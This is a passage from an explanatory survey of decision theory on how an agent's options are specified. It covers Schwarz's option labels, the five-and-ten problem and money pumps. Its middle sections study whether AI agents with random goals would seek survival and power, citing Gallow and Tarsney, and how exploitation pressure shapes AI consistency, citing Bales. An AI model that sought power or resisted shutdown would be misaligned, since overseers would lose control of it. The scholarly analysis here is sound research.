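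Hedden attributes to Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis the view that options are simply what the agent is able to do. Schwarz wrote in a blog post that this attribution is a mistake. The passages Hedden quotes give some support to each side. Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that an act is within the agent's power to make true, which would include Jane's fording the creek. Elsewhere he required, as a first approximation, that the agent can be sure the option is true if he wishes it to be, which would exclude Jane's fording the creek. Lewis required that the agent can make the proposition true "at will", but did not explain what that meant.

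Hedden himself argues that options are decisions. Jane should compare deciding to ford the creek, which may leave her soaked or injured, with deciding to turn back. To argue that decisions can meet all his requirements, Hedden draws on Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a mild poison later, and you will get the money whether or not you drink. You know that you will change your mind once you have the money, so it seems that you can't make the decision. If Bratman is right, an agent's beliefs determine which decisions are open to it, so two agents with the same beliefs will have the same options. Mullen (2018) defends a similar account, in which a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain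 they can make.

Another advantage of treating decisions as options is that it accounts for the effects of deciding itself. Schwarz notes that an anxious person may have good reason to settle a question just to stop worrying about it.

However, the ability to decide can also depend on the outside world. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, imagines deciding whether to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Without his knowledge, a guardian angel watches his brain and would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He therefore cannot make that decision, though someone with the same mind and no angel could. Hedden has replied that the demands of rationality no longer apply if an outside power would block the choice that seems best to the agent. Koon answers by replacing the angel with an imp that blocks only the decision to invest.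 Jumping into the woodchipper would still be worse than buying lottery tickets, so the demands of rationality still apply to him.

Koon also argues that if Hedden's requirements were correct, nobody could have any options. Any agent could have a duplicate with exactly the same mental state who is about to be killed by an unseen bus and has no time to decide anything. The duplicate has no options, because an option must be something the agent can do. If agents with the same mental state have the same options, the original has none either. Koon therefore drops the requirement that mental duplicates have the same options. This also removes Hedden's reason for limiting options to decisions, and Koon proposes that options are combinations of basic bodily movements instead.

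If options must be things the agent can do, Koon's argument is hard to reject. An agent's own list will sometimes include things it cannot do and leave out things it can. A planner's designer therefore has to allow for failed actions, as with McCarthy's rowboat, no matter how carefully the list is made.

### Gambles and commands

Schwarz has other objections to treating options as decisions. "Decide to shoot at the target" is as vague as "shoot at the target", so the marksman still lacks thousands of separate options. People can also be unsure of exactly what they have decided. Jeffrey's later account drops the demand for certainty. On this account, the agent chooses an assignment of probabilities to acts. The walker chooses to eat a blueberry with a probability of about 0.9 and a tutsan berry with a probability of about 0.1.

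Schwarz asks where these probabilities come from. Suppose a robot commands its motors to move it left, and assigns a 20 percent chance that a wall or a slippery floor will keep it where it is. Its option would then be "move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2". If it learns that the floor is probably wet, both probabilities in the option might change to 0.5. A programmer could build in a formula for walls and wet floors, but the formula would fail when something else interfered with the movement. The robot needs to learn what its commands do under different conditions, and Jeffrey's account does not explain how it could.

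Schwarz's solution is to let the robot assign a probability to choosing a command without describing the command's effects. For each command X, the robot's probability function includes a special proposition X\*, which works like a label. When the robot selects X\*, it becomes certain of X\* and sends the command. It remains unsure whether it will move left, but it can assign a probability to moving left given X\* and revise that probability after observing what happens. AI systems commonly do much the same with a *transition model*, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Schwarz suggests that human choices work this way too, with brain states that control behaviour in place of motor commands.

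These "virtual" options solve the marksman's problem. Each position he can adopt may have its own label, and no label entails another or contains any facts about wind or joints. In the berry case, the label for reaching out and eating leaves a 0.1 chance of poisoning, so its expected utility is −1, as it should be.

An agent's probability function can contain a label for an option that the agent cannot select. For example, a demon might strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. If the demon instead makes you turn right whenever you are about to turn left, and left whenever you are about to turn right, then being rational will leave you with whichever option has the lower expected utility. Schwarz excludes such cases by limiting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He admits that this may also rule out agents that merely suspect interference.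 A permission system that blocks an AI agent's tool calls is usually a milder case, because the agent can still issue the call and learn that it is likely to fail.

Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions of options, such as "eat a berry from the shrub", usually do little harm in practice. Where failure matters, the list can use "try" or "decide" instead. This advice is useful for language models, which receive many of their options in words. For example, "resolve the customer's complaint" assumes success, whereas "offer the customer a €20 refund" leaves open whether the customer will accept.

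### Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that taking the available action with the highest expected utility seems trivial, but ask what the available actions are. A deterministic program in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what else it could have done. Schwarz's definition partly answers this by counting as options whatever the program would have done with different beliefs and goals. But someone still has to specify the boundary between the program and its environment.

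That boundary can be hard to draw. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. Working on real hardware, the algorithm turned its circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation it would have produced an oscillator, and a list of possible designs based on that simulation would not have included the radio.

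Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause, usually represents the agent's action as a single point in a diagram of causes and effects. To evaluate an action, the theorist cuts the links between that point and its causes, sets the point to that action, and works out what follows. Soares and Fallenstein note that a real program's action arises from many transistors, possibly spread over several machines. If some actions need so much computation that the machine may overheat, a diagram that leaves out the transistors may not show this risk. They then turn to how an agent should evaluate its actions once it has a list of them.

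An agent with access to its own source code can choose badly even between two clearly described options. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own source code and the rules of the game, under which it gets whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the $10, I get *y* dollars", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

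Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. If the program searches for long enough, it will find the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. In that case S is true. The program takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half holds. It does not take the $10, and in standard logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So the second half holds as well.
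3. The program can go through this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if S has a proof, then S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. In symbols, where □ means "it is provable that", □(□S → S) → □S.
5. So S does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The logic is sound, and S is true. The program's mistake is to use S as an estimate of what the $10 bill is worth, when S is true only because the program does not take that bill. Researchers call such an estimate a *spurious counterfactual*. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* attributes the error to judging an option by what can be inferred from choosing it. The walker made a similar mistake, because the option "eat a blueberry" included a fact about the berry that she had no grounds to assume.

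Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a related problem. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so calculating the expected utility of taking the $10 involves dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. When it considers the best action, it assumes that its circuits have been hit, so it may judge that action to be worse than the poor one.

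One proposed repair, the "chicken rule", comes up in the online discussion *Issue with the 5 10 problem*. Under this rule, if the program proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10 instead. One participant observes that the argument depends on the program acting on its proof of S. The chicken rule is meant to prevent this, so that finding the proof would no longer ensure that the program takes the $5.

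*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the corresponding fix for agents that use probabilities, which is to take each action at random occasionally. An agent that plays many similar games will then learn what the $10 bill is worth. But random trials can mislead when other people predict the agent's behaviour. Suppose an employer who is an excellent judge of character is hiring a security guard. A guard who steals once, at an unpredictable moment, may get away with it, but one who is disposed to steal will not get the job. The random theft shows the value of "steal once, unpredictably" rather than "be a guard who steals".

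Schwarz's labels might help with the five-and-ten problem because they are logically independent of ordinary facts about the world. The fact that the program takes one bill would not by itself rule out the label for taking the other. Schwarz does not apply his model to this problem, but he suggests that the model might explain why people tend to treat their own choices as interventions from outside the natural order.

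### Predicting choices by counting options

The list of options also matters for predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goals. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek survival, resources and power whatever their goals are, because these things are useful for almost any goal. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*. Gallow tests it in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining an agent with randomly drawn desires. If the agent has *n* acts to choose from, he counts an act as "convergent", in a weak sense, when the agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it.

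The random draw gives each possible world (each way things might turn out) a number for how much the agent wants it. The average is the same for every world, numbers above and below it are equally likely, and the numbers for different worlds are independent. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, an agent comparing any two acts with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either one.

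With three or more acts, the chances depend on the list. Suppose an agent can stay, or can leave by road, rail or air. The table shows the results for four ways of writing its menu. The results hold if each way of staying or leaving leads to a different world and the numbers follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Where the route is random, each route has a one-in-three chance.

| Menu | 1/*n* | Chance of staying | Chance of leaving |
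|---|---|---|---|
| Stay; leave by a random route | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stay; leave by road; leave by rail; leave by air | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Stay indoors; stay in the garden; leave by a random route | 33% | 71% | 29% |
| Stay indoors; stay in the garden; leave by road; leave by rail; leave by air | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Splitting "leave" into three options raises the chance of leaving from 50 to 75 percent, because the agent can now pick the best of three routes. It also lowers the baseline from 50 to 25 percent. Each route's chance of being chosen equals that baseline, so none is convergent. But someone who saw only two options, staying and leaving, would compare 75 percent with 50 and conclude that agents with random desires tend to leave.

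In the third row, leaving falls below its baseline. This reflects a bias that Gallow proves for normally distributed desires, towards acts that leave less to chance. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

√(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs the act. The result is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.58 for one with three equally likely outcomes. Averaging over several worlds makes an extreme score less likely, and an act usually needs a high score to beat two or more rivals.

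Schwarz's Cover condition gives some guidance on which menu is correct. If the agent can choose its route, the list needs a separate option for each route. But the condition also requires an option for every way of staying that the agent could choose, and there may be thousands. The assumption that the worlds' values are independent also matters. If the agent hardly cares how it travels, the three routes will have almost the same value, and the chance of leaving in the second row will be close to 50 percent.

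Gallow draws a related distinction between *small-world* and *grand-world* decisions. In a small-world decision, at least two acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, the description of each world includes enough about the agent's choice to rule this out. Suppose an agent can press a button for an apple, a button for a pear, or a button for one of the two at random. If the descriptions include only which fruit the agent gets, no desires make the random button better than both of the others. If they also include which button it pressed, the agent might like the random button best because it enjoys surprises.

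The table treats leaving as a grand-world decision. If the worlds recorded only whether the agent had left, all three routes would lead to the same world, and the agent would have a 50 percent chance of staying however many routes the menu listed. Staying would then pass the test on the four-option menu, at 50 percent compared with a baseline of 25 percent, only because the menu listed leaving three times.

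Gallow thinks that real decisions are grand-world ones. For example, an agent that values calculating the digits of pi might not want to spend time turning humanity into raw materials. He proves that in a grand-world decision with random desires, each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. This minimum is 25 percent with three acts and 12.5 percent with four, so this guarantee also weakens as the list gets longer.

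Counting plans instead of single acts also makes a difference. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and an agent that reaches the last one must take it, there are five possible plans, and four of them begin with waiting. An agent with random desires therefore has an 80 percent chance of waiting on the first day. This is above the 50 percent baseline for that day's two acts, even though each plan's probability equals its baseline of 20 percent.

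Gallow accepts that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices later, but denies that this amounts to a desire for survival. Suppose an agent can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, it will probably play, because most of its plans begin with playing.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the claim about power without counting options. He compares situations by the *lotteries* they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers all of another's lotteries and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, since it can never do worse there and may do better. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every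 direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the situation with the larger set.

Listing an option twice adds no lotteries, so it doesn't affect this ranking. If the only final outcomes are "gone" and "still here", three reliable ways of leaving give the agent no more power than one. If "gone by road" and "gone by rail" are separate outcomes, the extra ways of leaving do give it more power. The ranking therefore still depends on how someone divides up the outcomes, though not the options.

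The ranking gives some support to the idea that agents will try to survive. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If the agent survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Tarsney concedes that this is an idealisation and that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

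He also proves that no ranking of situations by power can both compare every pair and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome (utility 0) and likes the others equally (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so it chooses the second. To predict the choice, an observer has to know which kind of agent is more common.

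Tarsney thinks the ranking is more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most goals would give an agent reason to seek such power, unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the agent's prospects were already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where none could hope for that much control, he expects the ranking to be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

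## Formal theory: when a choice may depend on the other options

Suppose the booking agent takes the Hanover train when a site lists only that and the direct train, but takes the direct train when the site also lists a coach. This violates Sen's condition alpha. Alpha describes a pattern of choices but doesn't explain what is wrong with violating it. A common answer is that other people can take money from an agent that violates it.

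### How a trader profits

Suppose a reseller exchanges train tickets for a fee of one cent, and can add a coach to its list or remove it at any time. The agent holds a ticket for the direct train and will pay a cent to exchange it for an option it prefers.

| Offer | Tickets on the list | Agent's ticket before | Agent's ticket after | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, Hanover | Direct | Hanover | 1 cent |
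| 2 | Direct, Hanover, coach | Hanover | Direct | 2 cents |
| 3 | Direct, Hanover | Direct | Hanover | 3 cents |
| 4 | Direct, Hanover, coach | Hanover | Direct | 4 cents |

After four exchanges, the agent has its original ticket back and is four cents poorer, and nobody has bought the coach ticket. The reseller can continue until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

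The pump works only if the reseller knows the agent's preferences and controls what it sees, and if the agent judges each offer on its own. Suppose the agent knows the reseller will make just the first two offers. If it accepts the first, it will accept the second too, and end up with a direct-train ticket and two cents less. If it refuses the first, it keeps the same ticket without paying. An agent that looks ahead will therefore refuse. An agent with a memory could instead refuse to pay for any ticket it has already given up. It would lose at most one cent, but would sometimes have to keep a ticket it would rather exchange.

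Looking ahead does not always help. *Rational choice*, by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, discusses a money pump for circular preferences. Alice prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so choosing any one of them from all three breaks alpha, because she would reject it in a pair with one of the others. She starts with A. On each of three mornings, a trader offers to swap what she holds for one cent, giving her C for A, B for C, or A for B. She knows she will accept any offer on Wednesday, and therefore on Tuesday too. On Monday, accepting leads to A minus three cents, and refusing leads to B minus two cents. She prefers A to B by more than a cent, so she accepts and ends up paying three cents to get back A.

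### Exploitation arguments about AI

Some researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that traders can lead any agent that does not maximise expected utility into a sure loss, that highly capable systems will avoid such losses, and that these systems will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, criticises each step.

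Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about preferences. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for one of them, *continuity*, which requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a million. These choices may be odd, but they don't guarantee a loss, as a money pump would.

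Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, has raised a similar doubt about *completeness*, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose the traveller has no preference between a quiet seat on a slow train and a cramped seat on a fast one, and a discount of one euro on either would not give her one. She is not indifferent, because an indifferent person would take whichever became cheaper. A trader might get her to swap the slow train for the fast one, and then to pay a euro to swap back, leaving her with her original seat and a euro less.

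But her preferences don't force her to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a rule that protects her from exploitation, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. If her strict preferences don't run in a circle and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, she can follow the rule without ever acting against her preferences. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. Either way, Thornley's rule makes her choice depend on what she has already turned down as well as on the menu. Offered the fast train or the slow one for a euro extra, she may take the slow one if the offer is new to her, but not if she has just given up the same seat without the extra charge.

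Bales mainly objects that a capable system need not be immune to every possible pump. Company boards face strong pressure to decide well, yet many vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep this method because few people exploit it, or because its benefits outweigh the losses.

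Immunity to money pumps matters only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to do so. A trader can't run a money pump that involves a rare mineral without access to the mineral. Consistent preferences also don't protect a system against fraud, threats or a trader with better information. Making preferences consistent takes effort that developers could put into making the system better at its work, and calculating expected utility exactly becomes intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to make AI systems somewhat more consistent, especially in situations that they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

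Online shopping is probably such a situation. A seller controls what appears on its pages and can test thousands of menus on a widely used model to learn how it chooses. The reseller's pump is crude, but a seller needs only one switch to make a profit if adding a coach to the menu moves an agent to a more expensive ticket.

### Good reasons to let the menu matter

In other cases an agent that changes its choice with the menu loses nothing. Sen describes a dinner guest who, out of politeness, doesn't take the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. If *x* is taking nothing and *y* and *z* are the two apples, the guest chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} and *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. This breaks alpha in the same way as the booking agent's switch, but that is no reason for the guest to take the last apple.

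A menu can also carry information. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* gives the example of a patient who prefers one physician to another until she learns that the first also offers homeopathy. Suppose, using invented figures, that she initially gives the first physician an 80 percent chance of being good and the second 70 percent. When she learns about the homeopathy, she lowers her estimate for the first to 50 percent and switches to the second. She doesn't want homeopathy, but its availability changes what she believes about the other treatments.

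People also respond to why an option is offered. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021), participants chose a newspaper subscription. In the second experiment, online access cost $99, and print and online together cost $125. Two groups also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription that included less for the same $125. One group saw it as an ordinary offer. The other read that the seller had included it by mistake after failing to update the website, although they could still buy it.

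Among people who chose one of the two non-decoy subscriptions, 18 of 30 took the joint one when the decoy was deliberate and 8 of 31 when it was a mistake. Without the decoy, 11 of 33 took it. People who saw the deliberate offer also rated access to the print edition as more important. The groups were small, and in the first experiment, where online access cost only $59, the corresponding difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Still, the two groups that saw the decoy in the second experiment had the same three options at the same prices, so a theory in which choice depends only on the set of options can't explain why they chose differently.

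It often makes sense to treat a menu as someone's deliberate selection. For example, a friend who recommends three restaurants has left out the bad ones. But a seller has other aims, and can add a print-only subscription just to make the combined print and digital subscription look like a bargain. A buyer who treats every menu as helpful advice is therefore vulnerable to a subtler version of the reseller's trick.

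### Testing choices against the agent's own aims

Ahmed asks what anyone could say to persuade an agent that its choices are mistaken by its own standards. His answer is to look for a series of decisions in which the agent's choices lead to an outcome that it would have rejected if it had chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. The agent is rational if there is no such series. In symbols, for every series of decisions T,

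C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*)

where T\* is the set of all outcomes the series could lead to, C(T\*) is the set of outcomes the agent would accept from that full list, and C\*(T) is the set of outcomes its own choices may produce.

For example, suppose you want one glass of wine when you can have none, one or two, but you take the larger amount whenever you choose between only two amounts. At a party, the host offers you a glass and, if you accept, lets you stop at one or have a second. You will end up with none or two, not the one you wanted. You would do better to ask the host beforehand to limit you to one, even though the limit adds no outcome that wasn't already available to you.

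Ahmed allows an agent to find several options on the same menu acceptable. Alpha then requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. For such agents economists usually add a second condition, *beta*. If two options are both acceptable on a menu, then when more options are added, either both remain acceptable or neither does. In symbols, if A is part of B and *x* and *y* are both in C(A), then *x* is in C(B) whenever *y* is. Together, alpha and beta amount to choosing from a single ranking that may contain ties.

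Ahmed argues that rationality requires neither condition. His example against beta concerns two children in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child but have your arms crushed, or save both children with the same injury. If the only options were to do nothing or to save one child, either would be permissible, because you are not morally required to make such a sacrifice. When you can also save both, doing nothing is still permissible, but accepting the injury to save only one is wrong. Adding the third option makes saving one child unacceptable and leaves doing nothing acceptable, so a person who chooses by these judgements breaks beta but passes Ahmed's test.

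Against alpha, he describes a diner who chooses desserts as follows.

| Menu | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| Fruit, ice cream, cheese | Fruit or ice cream |
| Fruit, ice cream | Fruit |
| Ice cream, cheese | Ice cream |
| Fruit, cheese | Cheese |

Ice cream is acceptable when all three desserts are available but not when cheese is unavailable, which violates alpha, and the diner's preferences between pairs form a cycle. But suppose the three desserts are spread over several restaurants, some of which may serve only one or two of them. At least one restaurant serves ice cream, and whatever else it serves, the diner will choose fruit or ice cream there. Both are acceptable from the full list, so the diner can always get an acceptable dessert by choosing the right restaurant. No argument would therefore show the diner that these tastes are self-defeating.

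Ahmed also thinks many money pumps prove too little. Alice paid three cents and ended up with something she likes less than the A she started with. But with circular preferences, she will always like something else better than what she has, so the trades give her a reason to change only if she would have rejected the result from the full list. Suppose she would accept any of the four possible results except A minus three cents. She can avoid that result by refusing to trade on Monday, because she can then make at most two trades. She went wrong by comparing only the two results she predicted, instead of asking which results were acceptable given everything she could still reach.

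This defence does not extend to the booking agent, which makes one definite choice from every menu. It takes the direct train from the full list of three. But if a site first asks it to choose between "coach" and "trains", it cannot reach the direct train, because it will take the Hanover train if it selects "trains" and a coach if it selects "coach". The same construction works for any agent that makes definite choices and breaks alpha. If the short menu is on one page and each remaining option is on a page of its own, no page will lead to the option that the agent chose from the full list. Ahmed's more lenient test therefore makes a difference only for agents that accept several options.

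The polite guest fails as well, if an apple counts as the same outcome whether or not it is the last. The host could ask the guest to choose which apple to put away, and then offer the one that remains. The guest would decline it and go without, even though they were willing to take an apple from the full basket. The guest has no reason to regret this, so the outcomes seem to have been described wrongly.

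### Describing the options more finely

The usual solution is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there are others" as different options. The guest then never chooses differently between the same two options, so the guest's choices do not violate alpha. The patient's first physician likewise becomes two options, one who offers homeopathy and one who does not.

Hudík proposes a rule for deciding when two options are the same. He represents each as a row of characteristics that the chooser perceives, such as the kind of fruit and whether it is the last piece. A table of ones and zeros, the *attention matrix* R, keeps the characteristics that the chooser takes into account and deletes the rest. Options *x* and *y* are the same for that chooser if

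*x*R = *y*R

The entry for "last piece" is one for a polite guest, so the two apples count as different options, but it is zero for someone who has never heard of the custom, so they count as the same option. Time and place always differ between any two choices, so without some such filter no option would appear on two menus.

However, an observer who may choose the characteristics freely can make any behaviour look consistent. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. If the observer describes its options as "a banana at time 1", "a carrot at time 2" and so on, its preferences are not circular. More generally, an observer can assign a high utility to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else, and the agent will then have maximised utility. Bales therefore also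 rejects the last part of the argument about advanced AI. We cannot predict anything about what a system will do from the fact that it will act as if it maximised expected utility, unless something limits the utilities it might have.

The same device would make the preferences of the agent that kept paying the reseller consistent. We could say that the agent prefers "the Hanover train with no coach on the list" to "the direct train with no coach on the list", and has the opposite preference when the coach is on the list. It would still lose a cent at every exchange. Sen himself thought that requiring consistency across menus would be hopeless if the description of each option changed with the menu.

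Hudík's rule limits redescription to differences that the chooser notices and cares about. An observer has to find out what those are, and one way is to predict new behaviour from them. If manners explain the guest's choice, the guest should also leave the last pear, and should take the last apple when nobody else is at the table. An explanation that fits only the choice it was invented for lacks this kind of evidence.

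An agent that acts for someone else can also be judged by what that person wants, the kind of outside standard Sen thought necessary. The traveller cares about her arrival time, the price and whether she can get a refund, but not normally about whether a coach appeared on a list she never saw. If the coach is listed because of engineering works, the agent serves her by changing its choice. If the coach's presence gives the agent no information about the trains and its choice still changes, either at least one of the two choices is worse for her, or she has no preference between the trains and should not pay to switch.

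### Consistent agents that see a different menu

An agent may also break alpha because it has misread or overlooked something. In a limited-attention model, the agent has a fixed ranking but evaluates only some of the options, its considered set, which can change with the menu. The booking agent may have switched because it ranks the direct train first but overlooks it when the list contains only trains. Or it may rank the Hanover train first but read only the first two results, so it misses that train when a coach takes second place.

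Under Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption about overlooked options, the switch shows that the agent considered the coach and ranked it below the direct train. It doesn't show which of the two trains the agent ranks higher.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI system that can mistakenly overlook options on the menu and consider options that are not on it. For example, someone who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature might receive one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the system interprets "economics literature" more broadly than they do. The system then chooses the best option from the menu as it has interpreted it.

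An *interpretation operator* I assigns to each menu S the set I(S) that the system takes it to be. Kops and Tsakas require it to be *monotonic*:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T)

Adding options to a menu never removes anything from the system's interpretation. For example, however badly the system interprets "economics" and "social science", it classifies every paper it considers economics as social science too.

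Under this assumption, an observer can infer a preference whenever enlarging a menu changes the choice. If the system chooses the Hanover train from the two trains, its interpretation of that menu must include the Hanover train, and so must its interpretation of the longer menu. If it then chooses the direct train from the longer menu, it must rank the direct train higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that a pattern of choices fits their model exactly when the preferences inferred this way do not form a cycle. Some preferences may remain unknown, so a system's recommendation can match its user's choice from every menu even if the two rank the options differently.

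Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Kops and Tsakas suggest that the interpretation could come from a retrieval step, in which a program fetches material before the model answers. But a retrieval program that returns a shortlist of fixed length is not monotonic, because a new item can displace an old one. The same is true of an agent that reads only the first two results. In either case, the inference about the two trains may be wrong.

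A stricter condition, *double monotonicity*, also requires the converse:

I(S) ⊆ I(T) exactly when S ⊆ T

Kops and Tsakas prove that if the system is right whenever it takes everything on one menu to be on another, the only mistake it can make is to relabel the options. This means it consistently takes each option for another and never takes two different options for the same one. Suppose the booking agent ranks the direct train first, the Hanover train second and the coach third, but mixes up their codes. It reads the direct train as the Hanover train, the Hanover train as the coach, and the coach as the direct train. The table adapts an example from their paper.

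| Menu | What the agent takes it to be | Choice | Is it on the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hanover | Hanover | No |
| Hanover | Coach | Coach | No |
| Coach | Direct | Direct | No |
| Direct, Hanover | Hanover, coach | Hanover | Yes |
| Hanover, coach | Coach, direct | Direct | No |
| Direct, coach | Hanover, direct | Direct | Yes |
| All three | All three | Direct | Yes |

Like the agent that kept paying the reseller, this agent chooses the Hanover train from the two trains and the direct train from all three options, but its ranking never changes. An observer can recover both the ranking and the mix-up. Offering the agent one option at a time shows how it reads each option. It reads the coach as the direct train and the direct train as the Hanover train, so the observer offers it the coach and the direct train to learn how it ranks the two trains. It picks the direct train, which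 shows that it ranks the direct train above the Hanover train.

For the twelve journeys in the original example, 12 single options and 66 pairs would be enough. But this works only if double monotonicity holds, and the observer would need the choices from all 4,095 possible menus to check that fully. The model also assumes that the system always makes the same choice from the same menu. Kops and Tsakas leave an extension to random choices for later work.

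Double monotonicity therefore makes it possible to compare the system's preferences with its user's, but the system may still recommend a ticket that isn't for sale. To exclude this, Kops and Tsakas add *idempotence*:

I(I(S)) = I(S)

The system must also leave an interpretation unchanged when it interprets it again. The agent in the table fails this condition because it interprets the direct train as the Hanover train, and would interpret the Hanover train as the coach. If applying a relabelling a second time changes nothing, the first application changed nothing either, so the two conditions together imply that I(S) = S. The system then interprets every menu correctly, recommends only what is on it, and meets the ordinary requirement of choosing by one ranking.

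Idempotence alone would not achieve this. An agent that took every menu to be the full timetable would be idempotent, but it would keep recommending the direct train after it had sold out. Requiring every choice to be on the menu, as a booking site does when it rejects invalid selections, is not enough either. Kops and Tsakas prove that this requirement alone allows any pattern of choices from the menu, so the choices reveal nothing about the agent's preferences. If the interpretation is also monotonic, the choices must fit a single ranking.

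These models also help in choosing a repair. If a system ranks the options correctly but misreads the menu, better labels or more training on what the labels mean may solve the problem. If its ranking differs from the user's, better labels won't help, and may make it more effective at choosing what the user doesn't want.

### Lists, pages and trees

A menu also has a layout. An online shop may show ten hard drives per page, so a buyer has to click twice to see the twenty-first. In *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, Oliva and Zahn (2018) describe such layouts with formal grammars, like those of programming languages. For example, a list is either a single item or an item followed by another list. A tree is either a single item or a branching point with smaller trees below it. A decision procedure specifies what the agent does at each part of the structure.

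They prove that a procedure's choices fit a single strict ranking exactly when it satisfies two conditions. It must choose the same item from a set however the set is laid out, and it must satisfy a version of alpha. Satisficing on a list fails the first condition. If *y* and *z* are good enough and *x* is not, a satisficer will choose *y* from the list *x*, *y*, *z*, but *z* from *x*, *z*, *y*.

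Oliva and Zahn also consider a looser standard. They collect every item that the procedure would choose from a set under some arrangement, and ask whether these items could all be tied for first place in a ranking. Satisficing passes, because its choices fit a ranking with two levels, good enough and not good enough. An agent that always takes the first item also passes, because every item comes first in some arrangement, and the agent's choices therefore fit a ranking in which everything is tied. Like unlimited redescription, this standard can make an agent look consistent even when the agent ignores what the options are.

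Taking the first item can still be sensible if the list is sorted by what the chooser cares about. A buyer who wants the cheapest dry red wine can select "red", then "dry", then the first bottle on a list sorted by price. These mechanical steps find the best option, but they depend on the list being sorted the way the buyer thinks it is. If the site sorts by the commission it earns instead, the same steps may lead to an expensive bottle.

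Agents can also divide a menu into parts, choose the best item in each, and then compare the winners, which is a natural way to handle a site with many pages. Oliva and Zahn show that if the layout also doesn't affect the result, the agent's choices fit a single ranking. With circular preferences, however, the result depends on how the site divides the options. Consider Ahmed's diner, who prefers fruit to ice cream, ice cream to cheese, and cheese to fruit. If the diner compares ice cream with cheese first, ice cream wins and then loses to fruit. If the diner compares fruit with cheese first, cheese wins and then loses to ice cream. A restaurant that wanted to sell cheese could ask the diner to compare fruit with ice cream first. Fruit would win and then lose to cheese, the one dessert that the diner would have rejected from the full menu.

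## Experiments that add, remove or reorder options

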